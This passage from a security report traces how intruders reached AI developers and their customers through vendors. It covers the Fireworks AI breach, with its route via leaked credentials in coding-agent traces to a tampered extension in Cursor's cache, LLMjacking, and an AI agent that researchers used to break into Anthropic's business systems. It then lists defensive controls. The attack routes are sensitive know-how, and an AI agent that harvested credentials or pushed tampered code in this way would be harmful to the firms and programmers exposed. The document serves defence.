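Mercor's files were valuable mainly for their contents. At Fireworks AI, the intruder found credentials that gave access to other companies' systems, which is much closer to what happened in Cloud Hopper.

Other companies pay Fireworks to run openly available AI models on text they send it. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Most of what follows is based on *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the notices that Fireworks and its customers later published.

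Fireworks first said that the intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of a model, in a limited number of customer accounts. These tests often fetch data from the customer's systems, so the settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data.

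On 9 November Fireworks reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete model weights". Of these cases, this comes closest to the theft that AI developers fear most. The weights were probably much less valuable than those of a leading developer's own model, because Fireworks mainly runs models that anyone can download, and its customers often adapt them only modestly. An incomplete set may also not run at all. But the breach shows that a company can lose weights from a vendor's computers while its own computers are untouched.

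The second report also described another intrusion, which began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The next day the attacker used the incident to reach those machines and run his own work on them, which affected more customer data. Fireworks' customers were exposed through their supplier's supplier, with which they had no contract.

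Fireworks blamed a group that sells stolen access to AI models. A thief who takes a company's key can let others use an expensive model at that company's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. Fireworks has not explained how the group got its internal credentials.

#### Uber and Notion

On 7 October, an attacker used valid credentials belonging to Uber's AI vendor to read driver's license data in a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alerts did not go off. Like the Australian construction company's security staff in 2016, Uber's were faced with a genuine login that belonged to a supplier.

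Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun containing it the day before, on 6 October, but Uber learned of it only on 9 October, when it cut the connections. If Fireworks had phoned every customer whose keys it held on the evening of the 6th, Uber might have closed the account before the attacker used it, though Fireworks may not yet have known which keys he had. The three-day delay was short by the standards of Cloud Hopper, but the theft took place during it.

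Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, did not hear from Fireworks until 2 November, 27 days after the first discovery. The exposed data included transcripts of people's conversations with Notion's AI assistant. The delay may have been shorter, because Notion's data could have been exposed in the second intrusion, on 24 October.

#### The route through Cursor

Cursor makes an editor in which programmers write code with the help of AI. Its account traces the longest route of the three:

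1. Cursor gave Fireworks a key to some of its online storage.
2. An attacker used the key to open a store of coding agent traces, which are records of what an AI program read, typed and ran while it worked on someone's code.
3. Some of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.
4. With those credentials, the attacker was able to put a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into Cursor's marketplace cache.
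5. On 29 October, Cursor's cache supplied the tampered extension for about 11 hours.

Passwords can easily end up in a trace during ordinary work. If a programmer asks an AI agent to find out why a program can't connect to its database, the agent may open the settings file, and the trace will then contain the database password. A company that keeps thousands of traces to test or train future models therefore also keeps a large, badly labelled collection of passwords.

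A marketplace cache stores copies of extensions so that programmers can install them quickly. By changing Cursor's copy, the attacker could tamper with an extension carrying the name of Anthropic's product without breaking into Anthropic. An extension can usually run code on the computer of whoever installs it, and a programmer's computer often holds keys to their employer's source code. Anyone who installed the extension that day could therefore have been affected by a break-in three steps away, at a company they had never heard of.

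The key may have looked harmless when Cursor issued it, since it gave access to stored records rather than a server. Under RAND's method for studying theft from AI developers, it might not have counted as a useful step, but the contents of those records made it one.

David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to all three customers' incidents. The incidents followed the discovery at Fireworks, and each company points to Fireworks, which makes a connection likely. But 23 days passed between that discovery and the tampered extension, so more than one attacker could have been involved, especially if the first group sold the keys.

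### Mixpanel and WorkOS

OpenAI had a smaller incident in November 2025 involving Mixpanel, a firm that measured how people used the website for OpenAI's API, which lets programmers connect their own software to its models. OpenAI announced that month that an attacker had copied a dataset from Mixpanel with the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's systems, and the dataset contained no passwords, keys or conversations with OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

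A list like this is mainly useful for writing convincing phishing emails. An attacker who knows that an engineer has an API account, and which organisation it belongs to, can send her a false warning about that account. Cloud Hopper often began with emails of this kind, so a breach that gives attackers no access to any system can still help them carry out another.

WorkOS, an identity service, could expose its customers to more harm than Mixpanel could, because it supplies login systems that other software companies build into their products. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported on 4 November 2026 that WorkOS and two other suppliers to software developers had disclosed hacks, at a time when thieves were collecting access tokens for AI services. The hack at WorkOS does not establish that an AI developer was among the victims.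 A thief who took a list of customers could do roughly what Mixpanel's attacker could, but one who took working administrator credentials might be able to log in as a customer's employees.

### Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, researchers at a firm called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through software from other companies. They used an AI agent and took less than 12 hours to find a way in, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached data in Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages.

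Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that the weakness was in third-party business software, which Anthropic then disabled. Anthropic said that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It added that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Anthropic was filing to list its shares at about this time, which gave it a commercial reason to downplay the incident but also a legal reason not to misstate it.

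If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office software and its models held. That is encouraging, because young companies are most casual about connecting new suppliers to their office software. The Slack messages are more worrying than the sales records, since they may contain unfinished work or passwords. The pay details could also help a foreign intelligence service find an employee unhappy with their salary.

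An AI agent broke into one of the world's best-resourced AI developers in half a day, but a single test is weak evidence of how often that would work elsewhere.

### How the cases compare with Cloud Hopper

| Case | Did someone break into the vendor? | What did they reach at a client? | For how long? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Packard, from 2010 | Yes | Networks and files of several clients | At least five years of eviction and return | APT10 and probably other Chinese groups |
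| Mixpanel, 2025 | Yes | Data about OpenAI's API customers, not OpenAI's systems | OpenAI did not say | OpenAI did not say |
| Mercor, 2026 | Yes | No reported entry into a client's systems | Up to seven days | Criminals, probably linked to TeamPCP |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No reported break-in; a contractor's own login | Use of unreleased models | At least two weeks | Hobbyists |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Yes, twice | Data of Uber, Cursor and Notion, and Cursor's extension cache | At least 6 to 24 October at Fireworks, perhaps with gaps | A group that sells stolen AI access, according to Fireworks |
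| Anthropic's business software, 2026 | Not reported | Sales, staff and IT data | Anthropic closed the access on the day of the report | Researchers |

The Fireworks breach is the closest match to Cloud Hopper. The attacker broke into a supplier, took credentials that its customers had issued, and used them to enter the customers' systems as the supplier. On the route through Cursor, he then searched for passwords inside the client, as in Australia. The main technical difference is that, like Silk Typhoon, he used keys and did not need a jump server.

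Only the first stage of the route is visible in the Mercor breach, where thieves broke in and took what the company held. This fits the view that labeling firms are a risk mainly because of what they hold, although the Mythos case suggests that this can include information about how to reach other targets.

No attacker in the table stayed at an AI developer or its vendor for nearly as long as the intruders at Hewlett Packard, who were there for years. Lapsus$ advertised its theft, the sellers of AI access generated activity on other people's accounts, Bloomberg learned the hobbyists' secret, and Cathedral reported itself. The criminals wanted money within weeks, and every way of getting it made them more visible. The shorter stays therefore don't show that AI companies' vendors are much better at finding intruders.

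The attackers identified in these AI cases are criminals, hobbyists and researchers, not spies. A spy with the same Fireworks credentials would have had no reason to tamper with an extension that thousands of programmers might install, because someone was bound to notice. The spy could have kept reading Cursor's traces and collected each new password as an AI agent wrote it down.

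## Controls that limit what a compromised vendor can reach

A client can do little to stop intruders from breaking into its service provider, but it has considerable control over what they can reach afterwards. CISA's October 2018 alert, *Using Rigorous Credential Control to Mitigate Trusted Network Exploitation*, lists measures to prevent or detect each stage of such an intrusion. CISA warned that no single measure is enough.

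Governments wrote most of this advice for clients of IT providers, but the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2018) noted that much of it applies to any outsourced IT service. An AI developer can also use some of it with labeling firms.

| Control | Step it breaks | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for each vendor and client | Crossing from one client to another | An intruder who collects every password on a technician's computer |
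| Rights for one task, then withdrawn | Entering the client | An intruder who acts while a job is open |
| A jump server the client owns | Moving around unseen | Keys to online services |
| Logs out of the vendor's reach | Hiding the theft | Anything nobody reviews |
| Keys that work only from named networks | Using a stolen key elsewhere | An intruder on the vendor's own machines |
| Less data handed over | Stealing from the vendor itself | Whatever the vendor needs for its work |
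| Contract rights to notice and evidence | Staying on after the vendor finds out | A vendor that notices nothing, or conceals it |
| An exit procedure | Returning through a forgotten account | Data copies the vendor keeps |

### Separate accounts and temporary rights

If the pump maker's provider uses one administrator password for all its clients, an intruder who steals it at the hospital group can also log in at the pump maker. The 2022 joint advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that providers not reuse administrator credentials across customers, and that customers put this in the contract. Separate passwords would have slowed the Cloud Hopper intruders, but only slightly where technicians typed them all into the same jump server.

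The provider also has to keep its clients' systems separate. In 2018 ASD investigated several web hosting companies where attackers had broken in through one client's vulnerable web service and taken over the system beneath it. That compromised every website on the system, and separate passwords for the websites would not have helped.

CISA advised clients to keep a provider's administrator accounts on their network separate from those of their own staff. A client can then disable all the provider's accounts without locking out its own staff.

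In a second alert that month, CISA told clients to set each MSP account to expire when the contract ends, and to consider keeping it disabled until there is work to do. In the Australian case, the intruder's first recorded login, on 19 September 2016, used a support account that was enabled at the time. If the company had enabled the account only for booked jobs, the login would probably have failed and left a warning in the records. Restricting the account to business hours, which CISA also suggested, would have helped much less, because APT10's working hours overlap with Sydney's.

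The intruder could have waited for a real job, when the technician's temporary rights would be active. He needed only 25 seconds on the server to install PlugX, and no practical time limit is that short. Temporary rights therefore work best with a second proof of identity. In 2017, CISA advised running the app that produces login codes on a phone or other separate device, because an intruder who controls the technician's laptop could otherwise get both the password and the code.

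Anyone with domain administrator rights can undo most of these restrictions by reactivating an account, removing its expiry date or creating another. CISA advises withholding these rights from MSPs and reviewing every week who has them. The review would catch a new administrator account but not the misuse of an existing one. If the provider has to maintain the domain controllers, CISA advises using domain administrator credentials only on those machines. An intruder who takes over an ordinary workstation then won't find the credentials in its memory.

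### A jump server the client owns

In Cloud Hopper, the jump servers belonged to the providers, but a client can require every vendor to connect through a jump server the client owns. Technicians connect over a dedicated encrypted link, prove their identity, and can then reach only the few servers they maintain. CISA recommends ending the link in a buffer zone isolated from the internal network, blocking everything the service doesn't need, and logging at least the failed attempts.

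If the client also records the sessions, it has evidence that doesn't depend on the provider. In the Australian case, a recording would have shown the support account installing a supposed writing tool on a server that checks passwords. Perhaps nobody would have watched it that day, but investigators could have reviewed it once the malware was discovered six months later.

A jump server used by several vendors is an obvious target because all their technicians log in there. CISA advised configuring servers to store no login details after a session, so an intruder has less to copy. ASD told providers to do sensitive work from a dedicated workstation. A malicious attachment is much less likely to infect that machine if the technician never opens email on it.

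None of this would have stopped Nobelium or Silk Typhoon from going straight to the online service.

### Logs the vendor cannot erase

A provider with domain administrator rights can switch off logging on almost any machine it manages. To keep the evidence, the client can send every log entry immediately to a separate server where the provider has no account. NSA and CISA's *Mitigate Risks from Managed Service Providers in Cloud Environments* (2024) suggests storing critical cloud logs in a form nobody can alter. An intruder may still stop new entries at the source, but the client can set an alarm that goes off when entries stop arriving. The intruders at Ericsson altered logs, and Silk Typhoon cleared them. Separate copies would not have prevented either theft but would have shown more of what happened.

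Government guidance differs on how long to keep logs. The joint advisory recommends at least six months for the most important ones, while CISA's 2018 alert recommends at least a year on the central server, and two years if possible. The average BRICKSTORM intrusion went unnoticed for 393 days, so a victim with exactly one year of logs would have lost the records of the first four weeks, probably including the break-in.

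A start-up with 15 employees has nobody to read logs full time, but it can compare the provider's logins with the work it has ordered. If the provider's account was active on a Sunday when nobody had requested work, someone should phone the provider. CISA recommended that customers agree with their provider in advance on what normal activity looks like.

The joint advisory also describes a simple technique called "intrusion canaries". The client changes its sensitive passwords, tells users the new ones outside the network, and watches for failed logins. Some failures will be typing mistakes, but an intruder who doesn't know about the change will try the old password. APT10's "Tuesday team", whose job was to check stolen logins, might have been detected this way within a week. The technique would fail against an intruder who captured the new password before trying the old one.

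Checks that rely on a program's name are easier to fool. CISA advised clients to monitor the use of compression tools, but PwC and BAE Systems found that APT10 had renamed WinRAR, a common compression program, "svchost.exe", the name of a normal part of Windows. It had disguised a file-transfer program the same way. A search for the programs' usual names would have missed both. Monitoring software can avoid this by identifying a program from its contents.

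The client should also monitor how much data goes to the provider. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, clients with good security are less likely to notice data going to a managed service provider than data going directly to the internet. The pump maker could record the size of its nightly backup and question any large transfer made at another time. This would probably still miss a thief who added two gigabytes to a 200-gigabyte backup.

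### Keys that work only from named networks

A stolen API key is much less useful if the service also checks where each request comes from. The NCSC's *Choosing a managed service provider (MSP)*, British guidance from November 2025, advises small firms to ask how a provider secures its connections, for example by restricting them to certain ranges of internet addresses. Many online services let customers restrict API keys to certain addresses too.

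Restricting a vendor's logins to its known network addresses might have stopped the thief who read Uber's data with its AI vendor's credentials, but only if he was working from his own computers rather than the vendor's. In Australia, the intruder connected from the MSP's real address and would have passed the check. The restriction is also weaker when a vendor runs its programs on a large cloud platform, where addresses change and other customers may use the same ones.

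The data a key gives access to matters just as much. Limiting Cursor's key to one folder would have helped only if the records in that folder contained no passwords. Before storing such records, a company can use software to find and remove credentials, though the software will miss some.

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one works. CISA recommends renewing the certificates for an MSP's encrypted link at least once a year, and suggests every six months. Like expiring passwords, replacing keys helps only if the thief has since lost access to the vendor.

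### Handing over less data

A labeling firm has to see the data it labels, so restricting the firm's accounts won't stop an intruder who controls the raters' computers from reading what is on their screens. The developer can limit how much data the raters can see at any one time. For example, if it releases 500 examples a day from a set of 100,000, an intruder who has access for one day would see 0.5% of the set.

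The developer can also have raters work on its own website, as Mercor says many of its clients did. The contract should then specify whether the vendor may record the raters' screens.

Access to instructions is harder to limit because every rater needs most of them. A developer can remove the model's name and the reasons for the rules, but raters who don't know why a rule exists will probably make more mistakes in unusual cases.

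An IT outsourcer often needs to see less than a labeling firm does. It can store backups without being able to read them if the client encrypts them first and keeps the key. This would have removed one of the easiest ways to read the pump maker's files, but a client who loses the key also loses the backups.

### Notice, evidence and certificates

New laws will oblige some providers to warn clients, but a contract can require more. ASD's *How to manage your security when engaging a managed service provider* (2025) says the provider must be obliged to report any incident that may endanger the customer's network. The joint advisory goes further by recommending notice of suspected incidents on the provider's own administrative networks. Under such a clause, Hewlett Packard would have had to tell clients about an infected jump server before it knew whether anyone had used the server against them.

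The NCSC advises small firms to write into the contract a deadline for the provider to warn them of an intrusion. A 24-hour deadline would have given Uber its warning two days earlier and might have spared Notion weeks of waiting. A deadline would not help when the provider hasn't noticed the intrusion.

A client also cannot easily tell whether a provider is keeping its promise. During Cloud Hopper, the NCSC advised clients to "demand evidence" instead of accepting a provider's assertions, as quoted by Computer Weekly. A contract can specify that evidence in advance. For example, it can entitle the client to login records for its accounts and let the client's investigators examine any machine that connects to its network. Such terms might have helped Sabre, whose provider allegedly limited the information it gave the company.

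A start-up has little power to negotiate such terms with a large provider, so its main option is to choose a different one. Wired-Gov's *Advice on managing enterprise security published after major cyber campaign detected* (2017) reports that the NCSC recommended "extreme caution" with MSPs that are unwilling to work closely with customers or share information.

Security certificates are easier to obtain than evidence of this kind. The NCSC recommends providers with recognised certificates such as Cyber Essentials Plus, the British government's minimum standard. Certificates help small clients that can't otherwise assess a provider, but they only show that it has met a set of requirements, not whether someone is using a technician's stolen login today. Hewlett Packard's own staff took at least two years to find the oldest known infection, so an assessor on a short visit would have had little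 chance of finding it.

CISA recommended an "independent security (not compliance) audit", which looks for real weaknesses and not only for missing policies. A start-up that cannot afford one can follow ASD's suggestion and ask a provider to demonstrate how it administers a customer's network. The demonstration could reveal problems that a certificate would not, such as a technician keeping every client's passwords in a spreadsheet.

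### Leaving a vendor

The joint advisory warns that clients can overlook MSP accounts when a contract ends. Expiry dates help, and CISA advises disabling any account that has been inactive for 30 days. But many keys have no expiry date, and an account that an intruder uses every week isn't inactive. An AI developer could leave a vendor in this order:

1. Check that the company can run every system without the old vendor's logins.
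2. Disable the vendor's accounts, keys, approved applications and network links, then delete them once it is clear that nothing important has stopped working.
3. Replace every other password and key that the vendor's staff could have read.
4. Remove the vendor from chat channels and shared folders, and recover any laptops.
5. Get written confirmation that the vendor has deleted its data copies, with a date for the copies in its backups.
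6. Watch for attempts to use the old logins.

The third step takes the most work. An outgoing IT company with domain administrator rights could have copied the entire account database, as the intruder did in Australia, so it is safest to assume that every password needs changing. Changing them all might take a 15-person company a day.

The fifth step depends on trusting the vendor, because a client can't search the vendor's computers for copies. This is another reason to hand over less at the start.

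An exit procedure might have stopped the hobbyists who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login, but only if the contractor had already finished the work. A merger or sale of the vendor, such as the one that created DXC, is another good time to take most of the same steps.

### How AI developers have handled vendors

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each cut off a vendor or its software after an incident. These cutoffs don't show how much access the vendors had beforehand, or whether anyone had reviewed it.

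It is hard for outsiders to verify whether a developer follows RAND's advice to plan supplier checks years ahead. To judge a developer's promise about vendors, they would need to know which kinds of vendor have standing access, how soon the developer removes it, and who checks that this happens.

### Priorities for a small developer

A start-up should begin by listing who has access, because it can't remove an account it has forgotten. The user lists in its email, code and cloud services show most of the accounts, and its payment records show vendors that those lists miss. For each vendor, the start-up should record what the vendor can reach, when its work ends, and which employee is responsible for closing its access. When Cloud Hopper became public, New Zealand's cyber security agency similarly advised organisations to audit administrative access, especially through third parties (NCSC-NZ,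 2017). It also said there was no suggestion that the campaign was targeting small and medium-sized companies, so a young developer can reasonably start with low-cost controls.

The next step is to cut vendors' standing access rights, starting with vendors that can create accounts or reset passwords. At most start-ups, these are the IT company and perhaps one freelancer. The AI developer should keep its own emergency administrator login where the vendor can't reach it, so that it can still get in if it has to shut the vendor out.

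The earlier invented example of 20 vendors gives a rough idea of how much these two measures help. Closing 8 forgotten vendors' access reduces the three-year risk of a foothold that leads to something important from about 3.4% to about 2.1%. If narrower rights then halve the share of footholds that lead anywhere important, the risk falls to about 1%. Neither measure requires the company to detect an intruder.

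After that, the company should replace keys whenever it changes vendors, and repeat the whole review several months before it starts training a much more valuable model. If it finds that its IT company has unrestricted access to the training systems, it will need time to move the work elsewhere, and few companies will delay an expensive training run to fix a vendor's permissions.

### Costs, and the case for outsourcing

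These controls make vendors slower and more expensive. If the provider's account stays disabled until someone approves a job, someone must be available to approve repairs when the email server fails at 3 a.m. NCSC warns that some security features may cost extra, and that faster response times probably will. NSA and CISA advise checking whether a cheaper level of service provides fewer logs. A client that can't review its own logs may hire a monitoring firm, but that adds another vendor with extensive access.

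Giving up outsourcing could make security worse. The Center for Internet Security's *Establish Basic Cyber Hygiene Through a Managed Service Provider (MSP)* points out that small organisations often lack both money and trained IT staff. NSA and CISA acknowledge that an MSP's focus and scale may let it provide better security at a lower price than a client could manage alone. At a 15-person developer, the alternative may be a researcher who installs security updates irregularly. The NCSC recommends installing important updates within 14 days, which a competent provider can do routinely.

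Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a start-up running its own IT has a 6% chance of a serious intrusion each year. A good provider cuts this to 2% but adds a 1% chance of an intrusion through the provider. Outsourcing therefore halves the total risk, from 6% to 3%. But if an intrusion through the provider does five times as much damage as other intrusions, because it lasts longer and reaches more, the expected damage is slightly higher with outsourcing (2 + 5 = 7, compared with 6). Limiting the provider's access reduces the damage such an intrusion can do. If it does only twice as much damage as the others, outsourcing is clearly better (2 + 2 = 4).

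A developer can also outsource some systems and not others. A provider can look after laptops and email while the developer's own engineers administer the machines that train and store its models, using separate accounts that the provider can't reset. The engineers would have to maintain those machines themselves, but they would have fewer to maintain than if the company outsourced nothing, and an intruder at the provider would have no direct route to the model weights.
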